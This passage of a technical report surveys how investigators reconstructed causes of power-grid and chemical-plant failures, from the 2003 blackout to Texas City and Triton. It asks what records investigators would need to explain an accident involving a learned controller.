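*Tracking the Blackout bug* (The Register, 2004) describes how the supplier, GE Energy, found the cause. GE's team first had to consider an attack. The Blaster computer worm had begun spreading three days before the blackout. It could not infect the control system, which did not run on Windows, but GE did not immediately rule out that the worm had contributed in some other way.

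About half a dozen GE employees, working with FirstEnergy and outside consultants, read through roughly a million lines of code. They reproduced the crash in a Florida laboratory only after inserting delays into the program while feeding it alarm inputs. The cause was a race condition, a fault whose effect depends on which of two processes reaches shared data first. Two processes had written to the same data structure at the same time, and the damaged data sent the alarm program into an endless loop.

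The two processes could collide only within a window of milliseconds, and the delays helped by giving them more opportunity to do so. GE found the fault about eight weeks after the blackout. According to GE manager Mike Unum, the software had run for more than three million hours at customers' sites without triggering it.

The relative timing of the processes was part of the cause of this failure, and neither a complete log of the alarm inputs nor an archived copy of the program would have preserved it. Replaying the same inputs through the same program would have produced normal alarms on almost every attempt. A learned controller could fail in the same way if the code that assembles its inputs has a similar timing fault.

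GE could at least recognise the fault when it found it, because two processes writing to the same place at once is a known programming error, and an engineer can point to the line of code that allows it.

### Solar inverters from Blue Cut to Odessa

An inverter converts direct current from solar panels into the alternating current the grid uses. Software from its manufacturer measures the grid's voltage and frequency and stops the inverter if either looks abnormal. In 2016 this software shut down a large amount of solar power in California during a disturbance that should have been harmless.

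In 2017 NERC, by then a corporation with the power to enforce standards, published its *1,200 MW Fault Induced Solar Photovoltaic Resource Interruption Disturbance Report* on an event of 16 August 2016. The Blue Cut wildfire caused 15 short circuits on transmission lines in southern California that day, and protective equipment cleared all of them normally. The one at 11:45 lasted about 42 milliseconds, yet solar plants over a wide area reduced their output by 1,178 megawatts (MW), roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. None of the plants had lost its connection to the grid.

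NERC and its western regional body formed a task force that included inverter manufacturers. NERC's *Inverter-Based Resource Disturbance Analysis* (2018) lists 26 solar developments and 10 manufacturers in the data gathering. The investigators attributed the loss to three responses in the inverters:

| Response | Approximate loss | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Trip on low frequency | 700 MW | The inverters miscalculated the frequency |
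| Momentary cessation | 450 MW | The inverters paused, as designed, when the voltage fell too low |
| Trip on excess direct current | 100 MW | Unknown when NERC published its findings |

These rounded figures add up to slightly more than the measured loss.

Some inverters tripped because they miscalculated the grid's frequency. An inverter works out frequency from the shape of the voltage wave, which the short circuit had distorted. The affected inverters got a result of 57 hertz or less, at which they were set to trip within 10 milliseconds. The real frequency never fell below 59.867 hertz. Many manufacturers believed that a NERC standard required inverters to trip instantly at 57 hertz, but NERC meant that part of the standard's curve only to permit tripping. The manufacturers involved recommended adding a delay so that the distortion could pass before an inverter could trip.

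A recorder on the transmission line would have captured the distorted wave and the true frequency, but not the false value that caused the trips, which existed only inside the inverters. An inverter reporting "underfrequency" while the grid is close to 60 hertz is a strong clue, but investigators still need the manufacturer to explain how the software calculated the frequency.

Protection against excess direct current had tripped the inverters behind the 100 MW that remained unexplained, just after they began a momentary cessation. Nobody yet knew why the current had risen, and NERC left the manufacturers to find out.

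Even the total is uncertain, because it comes from a control system that sampled the plants about once every four seconds, and some inverters resume after as little as 50 milliseconds. An inverter could therefore stop and restart between two samples. NERC warns that the real loss may have been larger and that some disturbances may be missing from the data. Once the local utility and the state's grid operator knew what to look for, they identified four such events on the day of the fire and seven more by May 2017.

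NERC's *900 MW Fault Induced Solar Photovoltaic Resource Interruption Disturbance Report* (2018) examines the loss of about 900 MW of solar generation during the Canyon 2 wildfire on 9 October 2017. Two more disturbances followed in the spring of 2018. Investigators had to request data from the plant owners after each one for NERC's *April and May 2018 Fault-Induced Solar PV Resource Disturbances Report* (2019).

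The problem then appeared in Texas, in disturbances near Odessa in 2021 and 2022. In the first, a short circuit at a gas-fired power station caused solar plants up to 200 miles away to reduce their output, according to pv magazine USA's *Solar inverter reactions to forest fires analyzed* (2022). The magazine puts the solar loss at 1,178 MW, which may be a copying error because it is the same as NERC's figure for Blue Cut.

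These investigations led directly to a recording rule. NERC's *Technical Rationale for Reliability Standard PRC-028-1* (2024) cites Blue Cut, Canyon 2 and Odessa as the reason wind and solar plants need monitoring equipment. The document appeared eight years after Blue Cut, and in that time many plants had no duty to keep the records that would have explained their behaviour.

### The Iberian blackout of April 2025

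At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, continental Spain and Portugal lost all power. Digital Substation, a trade publication, reports that Spain lost 25,638 MW of demand and took 16 hours to restore power, while Portugal lost 5,900 MW and took 12 hours.

ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission system operators, appointed a 49-member expert panel on 12 May 2025. The panel's two leaders came from operators in Austria and Hungary, which the blackout had not affected. The panel met 16 times and published a factual report on 3 October 2025 and a 472-page final report on 20 March 2026, almost eleven months after the blackout, according to ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026).

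The blackout was the first in Europe caused by too much voltage. Voltage on a transmission grid depends largely on reactive power, which flows back and forth without doing useful work. Generators can hold the voltage down by absorbing reactive power. If a generator doing this disconnects, the voltage rises further and may push the next one over its limit.

ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a briefing on the findings, sets out how quickly this happened:

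| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | Generators producing 355 MW disconnect in Granada |
| 12:33:16 | Another 727 MW disconnects in Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | Another 928 MW disconnects in five provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | All alternating-current lines to France and Morocco disconnect |

The panel found several contributing causes. Many renewable plants ran at a fixed ratio of reactive to real power, so they did not respond to the rising voltage. Some conventional generators absorbed less reactive power than the rules required. Operators manually switched shunt reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power, and could not connect the remaining ones in time.

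#### Trips that the panel could not explain

The panel could not find out why some generators disconnected before the blackout because their fault recordings were missing or had never existed, according to passages from the final report in WattClarity's *Final Report released ‘Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal’* (2026). The owners of those plants all told the panel they had no such data to provide.

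Like the investigators of the 2003 blackout, the panel also had trouble establishing the order of events, because many happened almost at once and some of the data lacked sufficiently accurate time stamps. Some generators were in parts of the network that the transmission operators could not fully observe, so the panel had to estimate how much power was lost when they disconnected. It warns that its list of trips may be incomplete.

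The quality of the evidence varied by country. In Portugal and France, the transmission operators collected the data and delivered it on time. Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout* reports that in Spain the panel had significant difficulty getting good data from several distribution companies and generators. Some of that data was still missing when the factual report came out. ECO News' *Without blaming anyone for the blackout, experts recommend improving monitoring* quotes the final report's summary, which still describes gaps. For the smallest generators, such as household solar panels, the briefing cites reports of tripping from only one inverter company.

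In his WattClarity article, Paul McArdle questions how complete the panel's diagram of root causes can be with these gaps. The gaps probably don't undermine the main explanation, because voltage measurements from the transmission grid show the rise, and investigators don't need a recording from every plant to establish that generators were disconnecting as the voltage climbed. The missing recordings matter more for individual plants. ENTSO-E says that many protection settings differed from the requirements or did not suit the needs of the grid. If a plant has no recording, investigators may be unable to tell whether it disconnected at a proper limit or too early. National authorities will need that information to assign liability, which the panel did not do.

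The panel recommended observing the system's behaviour more closely and exchanging more data between the companies that run and use the grid. It also recommended better monitoring and detection of oscillations, the swings in power and voltage that preceded the blackout. This should help control-room staff notice trouble earlier. But to explain why one plant disconnected, investigators need a working fault recorder with an accurate clock at that plant.

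### The North American rules in numbers

North America has two main standards for these records. PRC-002 covers selected parts of the transmission grid and the equipment connected to them. The US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approved the second version, PRC-002-2, and retired an older standard, PRC-018, in *Disturbance Monitoring and Reporting Requirements Reliability Standard* (2015). PRC-018 already required clocks to be within 2 milliseconds of universal time and data to remain retrievable for ten days. PRC-002-2 kept the 2-millisecond limit (NERC, 2014). NERC later proposed PRC-002-5 and a new standard for inverters to meet part of a FERC order on inverter-based generation.

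The new standard is NERC's PRC-028-1, *Disturbance Monitoring and Reporting Requirements for Inverter-Based Resources*. It applies to inverter-based plants in the bulk electric system and to others of at least 20 megavolt-amperes (roughly 20 MW) that connect at 60 kilovolts or more. It took effect on 1 April 2025, but owners have until various later dates to comply, as Ianni's *PRC-028 & PRC-029 IPs and Data Submittals* explains.

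| | Sequence-of-events record | Fault recording | Dynamic disturbance recording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contents | Breaker positions; inverter fault codes, alarms and operating modes | Voltage, current and power | Voltage, current, power and frequency at the main transformer |
| When it records | When a breaker changes position, or an inverter trips or rides through a disturbance | After a trigger, for at least 2 seconds in total | Continuously |
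| Minimum rate | None | 64 samples per cycle | 960 samples a second, stored as 60 values a second |
| Clock accuracy | ±1 millisecond; ±100 milliseconds for inverters | ±1 millisecond | ±1 millisecond |
| Retention | 20 days | 20 days | 20 days |
| Delivery after a request | 15 days | 15 days | 15 days |
| File format | CSV | CSV or COMTRADE | CSV or COMTRADE |

On a 60-hertz grid, 64 samples per cycle is 3,840 samples a second, enough to show a distorted wave like the one at Blue Cut in detail. CSV is a plain-text table format, and COMTRADE is a common format for these recordings. Shared formats matter because an investigation may involve recorders from many manufacturers.

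A fault code is the inverter's own label for the reason it stopped. Plants that began commercial operation after the standard took effect must record these codes. Older inverters must do so only if they are capable of it, and a letter from the manufacturer can prove that they aren't. Many of the plants that prompted the standard could therefore continue operating without recording fault codes. If a recorder breaks, the owner has 90 days to repair it or submit a repair plan.

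EPRI, a research institute for the electricity industry, compared PRC-028 with IEEE 2800, a technical standard for inverter-based plants, and noted that PRC-028 does not require dynamic recordings from individual inverters (EPRI, 2024).

#### Clock accuracy

The 100-millisecond limit for inverters is loose, because one clock can be 100 milliseconds fast and another 100 milliseconds slow, a difference of 200 milliseconds. The short circuit at Blue Cut lasted 42 milliseconds. With clocks that far apart, investigators could confirm that both inverters had responded to the disturbance, but not tell which had stopped first. Records from the plant's breakers and transformers can differ by at most 2 milliseconds, which is close enough to put most events in order.

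#### Retention and late requests

The retention periods look short compared with the timing of real investigations. Under the old ten-day rule, data from 14 August 2003 would have had to stay available until 23 August. NERC made its first request on 22 August, one day before that deadline, and its second on 26 August, three days after it. Under PRC-028's 20-day rule, data from the Iberian blackout would have had to stay available until 17 May, five days after the panel first met.

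After a blackout that makes international news, most companies will presumably save their data without waiting for a letter. The 20-day limit is a greater problem for disturbances that nobody notices at first, such as the inverter events that slow sampling may have hidden. A learned controller could also do harm gradually, perhaps by running a transformer slightly too hot for months. By the time the transformer failed, a plant that kept recordings for only the required 20 days would have deleted those from when the damage began.

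### Applying the rules to a learned controller

Suppose a learned controller runs a 100 MW solar plant. Every ten seconds it sets how much reactive power the plant absorbs, based on the local voltage, the plant's output, a cloud forecast and readings from two nearby substations. At 13:00:00 it cuts absorption from 30 megavars of reactive power to 5. Over the next few seconds the voltage rises above 110% of normal, the inverters trip and a breaker opens.

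PRC-028 would give investigators a good account of what the plant did. The dynamic recording would show the fall in reactive power and then the rise in voltage, at 60 values per second. The fault recording would show the voltage wave as the inverters tripped, and the sequence-of-events record would contain the inverters' fault codes and the time the breaker opened. The dynamic recording would also cover the previous 20 days, during which the controller made about 170,000 decisions. Investigators could look for earlier times when the plant suddenly reduced its absorption and see what happened.

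These records would not contain the controller's command, because the standard covers electrical measurements, breaker positions and messages from the inverters, but not instructions sent between programs. The same fall in reactive power could follow a decision by the controller, a number typed in by an operator, a fault in the inverters or a false command from an intruder. Investigators would need other evidence to identify the cause.

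The fault recording would probably also begin too late. It has to include only the two cycles (33 milliseconds) before its trigger, and in this example the trigger is the high voltage, which came seconds after the decision. Two seconds of detailed data suit an inverter that reacts within milliseconds, but a slower controller may have made its mistake before the recording began.

The recordings would contain values close to two of the controller's four inputs, the local voltage and the plant's output. These values might differ from the ones the controller used, just as the frequency inside the inverters at Blue Cut differed from the grid's. The recordings would lack the cloud forecast, the substation readings, the controller's state, its model version and the other items that a replay needs. If staff replaced the model the next morning, the required records would not show the change.

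A failure to act would leave even less evidence. Suppose a fault elsewhere raised the voltage, and the controller left absorption at 30 megavars when it should have increased it. The dynamic recording would show a nearly flat line for absorption, whether the controller had processed the rise and held its setting or had crashed an hour earlier. FirstEnergy's charts looked much the same in 2003 while the computer feeding them was down.

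| What investigators need to know | What PRC-028 would provide |
|---|---|
| What the plant did | Detailed electrical measurements and breaker times |
| Why the inverters tripped | Fault codes, at least from newer inverters |
| What the controller commanded | Nothing direct; only the plant's response |
| What the controller received | Approximate values for inputs measured at the plant |
| What it remembered from earlier steps | Nothing |
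| Which model version was running | Nothing |

The existing recorders could hold some of this with little extra work. A change of model version is a change of state, like the opening of a breaker, so a plant could enter the new version's hash in its sequence-of-events record. It could also store each command alongside the dynamic recording, using the same clock, so that investigators could match the command to the electrical response that followed. At one command every ten seconds, this would add only 8,640 entries a day. The inputs and the controller's memory would still need their own log, which could be synchronized to the same clock.

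Many learned controllers would fall outside these standards. PRC-028 applies to inverter-based power plants, not to chemical plants or data centre cooling systems. Even on the grid, a learned program that advises control-room operators may not be part of any equipment the standard covers.

### How far the comparison with inverters goes

Before PRC-028, inverters posed much the same problem for regulators as learned controllers do now. Plant owners ran software from suppliers that they could not easily inspect. It worked well in ordinary conditions but behaved unexpectedly in rare ones. Investigators could measure the effect on the grid but needed the manufacturers to explain it. The same software also ran at many sites, so one weakness could affect hundreds of megawatts at once. A weakness in a widely used learned controller could also affect many sites at once.

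NERC responded by requiring the device to record why it stopped. This works for inverters because an engineer has written a rule for each reason. The code for underfrequency refers to a specific threshold and delay, in this case 57 hertz and 10 milliseconds. Once the investigators at Blue Cut knew which rule had tripped the inverters, they could see that the delay was too short, and the manufacturers could propose a longer one.

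The learned controller at the solar plant has no such rule for choosing 5 megavars instead of 30. Its supplier could provide codes for the ordinary software around the network, such as "input missing" or "output limited". In the pump accident, a code for a missing input might have revealed the problem immediately. But if all the inputs had arrived and the output was within its limits, there would be no code to report. The supplier could add separate software to label the decision anyway, but the label would be a guess at the reason, and investigators would have to check it.

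Inverters are also easier to test after the event than learned controllers. Whether an inverter trips depends mostly on a short stretch of voltage and current at its own terminals. A fault recording therefore contains much of what engineers need for a laboratory test, in which they play the recorded wave into an inverter of the same type, with the same software and settings, and see whether it trips. A learned controller may combine hundreds of readings with an hour of memory, so a two-second voltage recording would contain only a small part of its input.

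The effects of repairing a learned controller are also harder to predict. Adding a delay to an inverter's frequency trip changes one rule, and an engineer can work out fairly well what else it will affect. Retraining a neural network to correct one decision may change its response to other conditions, so the supplier has to test those again.

Even with inverters, a code sometimes explains very little. The manufacturers knew that excess direct current had tripped the last 100 MW at Blue Cut and which protective rule was responsible, but ten months later they were still trying to find out why the current had risen.

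## Accident investigation in process plants and the limits of plant data

A process plant, such as a refinery or a chemical works, makes its product by heating, mixing and separating fluids. Its accidents often develop over hours, so investigators usually have a long record of routine measurements to work from. But the instruments may have been wrong, and the data historian, which stores the measurements, may have discarded readings the investigators need.

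In the United States, the Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB) investigates many of the most serious of these accidents. Congress created this small agency in 1990 after growing frustration that other federal bodies were not investigating chemical disasters adequately. President Trump has proposed cutting its funding, and the White House argues that two larger agencies already do the same work, according to Insurance Journal's *Trump Admin Wants to Close Watchdog on West Virginia's Chemical Disasters* (2026).

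### The Texas City explosion

On 23 March 2005, operators at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, were restarting a distillation tower after a month of maintenance. They pumped flammable liquid into it for more than three hours without removing any. The 52-metre tower overflowed, and relief valves sent the liquid to a drum whose stack was open to the air. The liquid spilled from the stack and formed a vapour cloud, which exploded at 13:20, killing 15 people and injuring 180. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007) describes the accident and the investigation.

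#### Securing the site

The CSB's investigators arrived the next morning, but benzene from damaged tanks kept them out of the blast area until 1 April. By then, rescuers had moved wreckage and vehicles to reach the victims. Operators and emergency crews had also turned valves to isolate the unit, and nobody had written down the original positions. The investigators could reconstruct only some of them from interviews.

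BP set up its own team immediately and gathered evidence jointly with the contractors involved. Its interim report, *Fatal Accident Investigation Report* (2005), appeared seven weeks after the explosion. The CSB took two years, reviewing more than 30,000 documents and conducting 370 interviews.

#### Building the timeline

Investigators build a timeline by checking plant data, alarm logs and witness accounts against each other. At Texas City, they timed the explosion from hundreds of alarms at 13:20:04. Two operators said they had started shutting off the furnace fuel about 15 seconds after hearing of the overflow by radio, and the control system's data confirmed that the fuel valve closed five seconds before the blast. The investigators combined the recorded pressure with tests of the relief valves to work out when each one opened, the first at 13:13:56.

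The plant data showed only when the operators acted, and investigators learned why from interviews. The control-room operator had closed the tower's outlet valve because he believed he had instructions not to send the heavy product to storage. Nobody had written the instruction down, and the operators outside thought it concerned the light product.

The operator also believed that the level in the tower was falling. The level transmitter covered only a short span near the bottom of the tower, and its reading dropped steadily as the tower filled. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board calculated the real levels afterwards:

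| Time | Reading on the operator's screen | Actual level |
|---|---|---|
| 11:16 | 93% | 20 m |
| 11:50 | 88% | 30 m |
| 12:42 | 80% | 43 m |
| 13:04 | 78% (about 2.4 m) | 48 m |

A material balance can give the real level by adding up the liquid that went in and subtracting what came out. But the outflow meter was wrong too, showing about 4,100 barrels a day leaving through a shut valve. Over three hours, a balance based on that reading would have given a level about 7 metres too low.

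#### Testing the instruments

The transmitter measured the weight of a solid body, called a displacer, that hung in the liquid. Rising liquid buoys up the displacer, and the transmitter converts the lost weight into a level. Once the displacer is completely submerged, adding more liquid makes no difference, and the reading depends only on the liquid's density. As the furnace heated the liquid, it became less dense and supported the displacer less, so the reading fell.

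The investigators tested the transmitter in place and then in a workshop, using three liquids of different densities. They found that it would read 100% when submerged in a liquid with a specific gravity (density relative to water) of 0.705. The hot liquid at the bottom of the tower had a specific gravity of about 0.55. Dividing 0.55 by 0.705 gives 0.78, which matches the 78% on the operator's screen.

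The data sheet that technicians should have used for calibration dated from 1975, when the tower was part of a different process and held a different liquid. Even an updated sheet might not have helped, because the sheets were kept in an engineer's office and technicians did not usually receive them.

For each failed instrument, the investigators drew a fault tree, a diagram of the failure's possible causes, and eliminated those that the tests did not support. A separate high-level switch should have sounded an alarm during the night, but its internal parts were worn and binding. The drum's alarm was too badly burned to test, but its float had a hole and contained water, sediment and a hydrocarbon mixture different from the tower's, so the hole had probably formed before the accident. The investigators never established why a vent valve opened on some attempts and not on others.

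If a learned controller had been running the tower, a replay would have to use the false 78% reading. A what-if replay could use 100%, the transmitter's maximum reading, to test whether correct calibration would have changed the controller's action.

#### Working back to causes

The investigators then used a logic tree to work back from the explosion, asking at each step what had made the event possible. The operator kept feeding the tower partly because of the false reading, but his screens also made the mistake harder to notice because they showed the flow into the unit and the flow out of it on different pages. He had worked 12-hour shifts for 29 consecutive days and was running two other units. BP had cut staff and combined control-room jobs, although its own reviews had recommended a second operator for startups.

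Older plant data showed that the day's events had precedents. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board examined 19 startups from the previous five years and found that most had departed from the written procedure. It also found eight serious incidents involving the same drum between 1994 and 2004, and the refinery's owners had investigated only three of them. BP had software for reporting operation outside safe limits, but nobody had activated its reporting feature or entered an upper limit for the tower's level.

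### Duties under the US process safety rule

The US federal regulation *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals* applies to employers that handle listed substances above set amounts or, with some exceptions, 10,000 pounds (4.5 tonnes) or more of flammable liquid or gas in one place.

The rule requires written procedures for managing changes to chemicals, technology, equipment and operating procedures, known as management of change or change control. Before a change, the employer must consider its technical basis, its effect on safety and health, how long it will last and who must authorise it. Before the changed process starts, the employer must train the staff whose work the change affects. The rule also covers temporary changes, and the only exception is a "replacement in kind", which is one that satisfies the design specification.

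Employers must also investigate any incident that caused a catastrophic release or could reasonably have caused one. The team needs at least one person who knows the process, and its report must include the contributing factors and any recommendations.

| Duty | Deadline | How long the employer must keep the record |
|---|---|---|
| Incident investigation | Start within 48 hours | Report: five years |
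| Process hazard analysis, a study of what could go wrong | Update at least every five years | Life of the process |
| Compliance audit | At least every three years | The two latest reports |
| Change control | Before the change | No period given |
| Plant measurements and alarm logs | None | No period given |

The process safety rule has a serious gap: it has nothing like the recording requirements that NERC wrote for solar and wind plants. A plant could start its investigation within 48 hours and keep the report for five years, as the rule requires, and still lose the underlying measurements. The CSB could compare 19 startups only because BP still had the data.

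The rule is stronger on access to trade secrets. Employers must give incident investigators the information they need even if it is a trade secret, although they can ask for a confidentiality agreement. But this duty falls on the employer, who may have no model to hand over if a supplier runs the learned controller on its own servers.

### How a historian discards readings

Plants with thousands of sensors produce more readings than their operators want to store, so data historians usually filter them. The PI historian, made by the software company AVEVA, filters them in two stages.

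#### The deadband

An interface program collects readings from the control system and sends some of them to the historian. AVEVA's *Exception reporting* explains that the interface ignores any reading inside a deadband, a range around the last value it sent. When a reading falls outside the deadband, the interface sends that reading and the one just before it. A typical deadband is 1% of the instrument's span, according to AVEVA's *ExcDev, ExcDevPercent, ExcMax, and ExcMin*. GE's *Notes on Collector and Archive Compression* describes the same method in another historian.

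On a pressure gauge with a span of 50 bar, a 1% deadband is 0.5 bar. Suppose a controller reads this gauge directly and starts a standby compressor whenever the pressure is below 5.7 bar. The pressure is steady at 6.0 bar, dips to 5.6 bar for three seconds and recovers:

| Time | Pressure | Difference from last value sent | Interface | Controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14:00:00 | 6.0 bar | – | Sends 6.0 | Does nothing |
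| 14:00:01 to 14:00:03 | 5.6 bar | 0.4 bar | Ignores the readings | Starts the compressor |
| 14:00:04 | 6.0 bar | 0.0 bar | Ignores the reading | Sends no new start command |

The historian does not store the dip. If investigators rerun the controller on the historian's data, it receives 6.0 bar throughout and leaves the compressor off, but the command log records a start command at 14:00:01. They might conclude that the controller had malfunctioned or that an intruder had sent the command, when the controller had followed its rule.

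A time limit can occasionally capture such a reading. If the limit is ten minutes, the interface sends the next reading after ten minutes without sending one, whatever its value. With one reading a second, a three-second dip has about a 0.5% chance of containing the reading that gets sent. Even then the record would be misleading, because the recovery to 6.0 bar is also a change of only 0.4 bar, too small to be sent before the next time limit. The historian could therefore show the pressure taking up to ten minutes to recover.

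Investigators also need to know which program collected the data, because the settings stored in the historian may not be the ones that filtered the readings. Bregenzer (2023), in *Exception Compression and their Impacts On PI System Performance*, notes that AVEVA's newer "adapters" can apply a deadband but ignore the one set for the individual measurement, and that its "connectors" apply none.

#### The swinging door

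Readings that pass the deadband go through a second filter, which AVEVA's *Compression testing* calls swinging-door compression. If several readings lie close to a straight line, the historian can store only the first and last and later redraw the line between them. It has to select which readings to keep as they arrive, before later readings are available.

At any moment the software works with three values: the last archived value A, the latest reading S, which it is holding temporarily, and the new reading N. It also has a permitted error d. It calculates three slopes, where the t's are the times of the readings:

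maximum slope = (S + d − A) / (tS − tA)

minimum slope = (S − d − A) / (tS − tA)

reference slope = (N − A) / (tN − tA)

If the reference slope lies between the other two, the software discards S and holds N instead. It then recalculates the limits, which can only narrow. If the reference slope lies outside the limits, the software archives S and starts again from there.

Suppose a temperature sensor has a permitted error of 1 degree. It reads 100 degrees at the start, 101 after ten seconds, 103 after twenty and 101 after thirty.

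| New reading | Limits on the slope, in degrees per second | Reference slope | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 103 at 20 s | 0.00 to 0.20 | 0.15 | Discards 101, holds 103 |
| 101 at 30 s | 0.10 to 0.20 | 0.03 | Archives 103, holds 101 |

The archive now contains 100 degrees at the start and 103 at twenty seconds. A query for the temperature at ten seconds returns 101.5, halfway between them. The real reading was 101. This half-degree error is well within the permitted one degree and would hardly show on a chart. But if a controller opens a cooling valve above 101.3 degrees, a replay from the archive would open the valve when the real controller kept it shut.

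AVEVA's *Compression deviation* explains that with compression turned off, the historian archives every reading that passes the deadband. The dip to 5.6 bar does not pass it, so it would still be missing. Removing the deadband as well helps, but if the interface collects one reading a second and the controller takes ten, nine in every ten of the controller's inputs will never reach the historian.

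### Evidence inside a PLC

The PLC that drove the equipment may hold evidence that the historian lacks. An investigator would want the PLC's control program, settings, event log and working memory, but each has limits as evidence.

A programmable logic controller (PLC) reads its inputs, runs its program, sets its outputs and repeats, often many times a second. Each cycle normally overwrites the previous values. A memory image taken an hour after an accident therefore contains readings from that later time, along with any counters, timers or latched alarms that survived. Working memory usually loses its contents without power. Restarting a stuck PLC is often the quickest way to get a plant running again, but it can erase the state that caused the problem.

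The event log may be only a short list of faults, restarts and program changes, with new entries overwriting the oldest. It typically omits the input values behind each output. Deterministic replay, which Walkup and colleagues tested on a real PLC, requires those values, so a plant can use it only if it started logging them before the incident.

Data can also be hard to extract from a PLC. Many PLCs use proprietary protocols, and the practical way to read them is with the manufacturer's engineering software. That software retrieves the data through the PLC's firmware (its built-in operating software), so an intruder who has altered the firmware could make it return a clean copy of the program. On some models, a specialist can bypass the firmware by reading the memory chips directly through a test connection on the circuit board, but this may require opening the device and taking it out of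 service.

A network capture, which records the messages between computers, is a useful independent source. If someone loaded a new program into the PLC over the network, the capture may contain the whole program, the time it was sent and the address of the computer that sent it. Investigators may need to decode a proprietary protocol to read it. The capture will not include signals from sensors wired directly to the PLC, or a program loaded from a laptop plugged into the PLC.

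Most of this evidence depends on preparation, which specialists call forensic readiness. A plant can keep a verified copy of every PLC program with its hash, send event logs to a separate computer, record traffic at the points where engineers' computers connect, and decide in advance who will copy a PLC's memory before anyone restarts it. The same plan should cover learned controllers. If one runs on the PLC, a memory image may contain its parameters and state, including values missing from the logs.

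### Triton: an attack mistaken for a fault

In 2017, intruders attacked a Triconex safety system, made by Schneider Electric, at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. Their software, known as Triton or Trisis, could replace the logic in the system's controllers.

The first shutdown came on a Saturday evening in June, when only a skeleton crew was on site. Engineers examined the mechanical equipment and control engineering, but nobody did a cybersecurity analysis, CyberScoop reports. They decided a malfunction had caused the shutdown and restarted the plant. Julian Gutmanis, a security specialist who worked on the case, said Schneider had blamed a mechanical failure, according to Dark Reading's *Triton/Trisis Attack Was More Widespread Than Publicly Known*.

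The intruders stayed in the network for two more months and ran their programs several times. In August they disrupted six safety controllers, compared with one in June. The *Cyber Risk to Mission Case Study* (2022) describes how a check on the controllers' code failed this time and the system shut the plant down safely, which led to an internal investigation that found the malware. Each outage lasted about a week. The security company Dragos reports in *TRISIS Malware* (2017) that its team discovered the software in mid-November.

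Equipment faults are common and attacks on safety systems were almost unknown, so a malfunction was a reasonable first guess in June. Accepting that explanation without checking for an intruder was a mistake. Comparing the controller's program and memory with an approved copy, and reviewing who had connected to it, might have revealed the attack two months earlier.

### Applying plant practice to a learned controller

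Change control is probably the most useful part of this practice for learned controllers. If a plant treats every retraining as a change, investigators will have a dated form stating the reason for the new model, its expected effect on safety and the name of the person who approved it. Adding the model's hash would link the form to the exact version of the model.

It is less clear that the process safety rule requires such a form. The rule's binding text does not mention software. Its appendix in the Code of Federal Regulations lists "computer program revisions" among equipment changes, but is only guidance. A plant might also argue that a retrained model is a replacement in kind. If the specification requires only that the controller hold a level between 40% and 60%, the old and new models could both satisfy it and still respond very differently to a failed transmitter. Treating new parameters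 as a program revision seems closer to the rule's purpose.

A plant cannot complete an approval form for each update to a controller that updates itself every second. The plant could approve the learning method and its limits once, but that form would not show investigators which parameters the controller was using at the time of an accident.

The safety review is also harder because the effects of retraining are difficult to predict. The technical basis for the change would be mostly test results, so the plant needs to keep the tests and their data with the form. After an accident, investigators could then check whether anyone had tested conditions like the ones that caused it.

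Instrument testing would not work as well on a machine-learned controller. Tests with three liquids were enough to explain the Texas City transmitter's readings because, once the transmitter was submerged, they depended on a single property of the liquid. The output of a network with 300 inputs can depend on all of them together, and trying just two values of each input in every combination would take about 2 × 10^90 tests. Investigators could test conditions close to those of the accident, but the results might reveal little about how the controller behaves in other conditions.

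Change control can also miss a change in the plant that makes an unchanged model unsuitable. The Texas City tower held a new liquid, but the transmitter's data sheet still described the old one. A learned controller similarly depends on training data that reflect the feedstock, sensors and equipment of the time. When a plant switches feedstock, its change form will probably list the affected procedures, alarms and instruments. Unless someone also lists the models trained on the old feedstock, the controller will keep the same hash and approval date, and investigators will find no reason in the change records to suspect it.

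## Investigated failures of learned driving systems, and the missing cases from infrastructure

Investigators did not have to explain the output of a learned controller in any of the blackouts and plant accidents described so far. The public accounts of learned controllers at Google, Yokkaichi and Fadhili cover savings and safeguards, not investigations of harm. The closest evidence comes from cars, where investigators have reconstructed what driving software computed in the seconds around a crash.

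### Why infrastructure cases are hard to find

Several organisations maintain public databases of harm involving AI. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) compares their definitions of an incident. The AI Incident Database includes near misses as well as harm. The OECD's monitor counts only actual harm, including disruption of critical infrastructure. AIAAIC covers events that have become public. The OECD's monitor finds its cases in news reports, and the other two also accept submissions from the public.

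These methods will miss an accident if nobody outside the plant knows that AI was involved. If the hypothetical pump had supplied a town, the local newspaper might have reported a broken pump and a day without water, and the repair record would have listed ruined seals. If neither mentioned the learned controller, the accident would not appear in any of the databases.

Even a listed incident may lack a root-cause analysis. The AI Incident Database offers several classification schemes, one of which records the technical cause and whether it is known or only possible. Sidhu and colleagues note that nobody has applied any of them to the whole database. An entry based on a news article can't include logs that the operator never released.

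The lack of public cases probably has other causes too. Few plants have announced that a learned controller directly operates their equipment. Where the controller only advises, a person enters the final command, and the accident report may attribute the harm to operator error. Suppliers and operators have commercial reasons to keep their findings private, and the US process safety rule requires employers to retain accident reports but does not require publication. Under the EU's AI Act, a disruption of critical infrastructure is a reportable "serious incident" only if it is both serious and irreversible.

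Interlocks also hide mistakes. If a controller commands a dangerous valve setting and an interlock blocks it, there is no accident to report. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for collecting near misses involving AI. The shortage of public cases is therefore weak evidence that learned controllers are safe.

### How driving software reaches a decision

Driving software works in stages. It locates the car on a map, detects and labels nearby objects, predicts where they will go, plans a path, and then steers and brakes. In *Testing autonomous vehicles and AI*, Fernández Llorca, Hamon and colleagues (2024) conclude that AI has a large role in every stage except the last, where its role is somewhat smaller. Engineers write many of the rules that connect the stages. For example, a learned model might label an object as a bicycle, while code written by an engineer determines how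 the car responds to bicycles.

### Uber in Tempe, 2018

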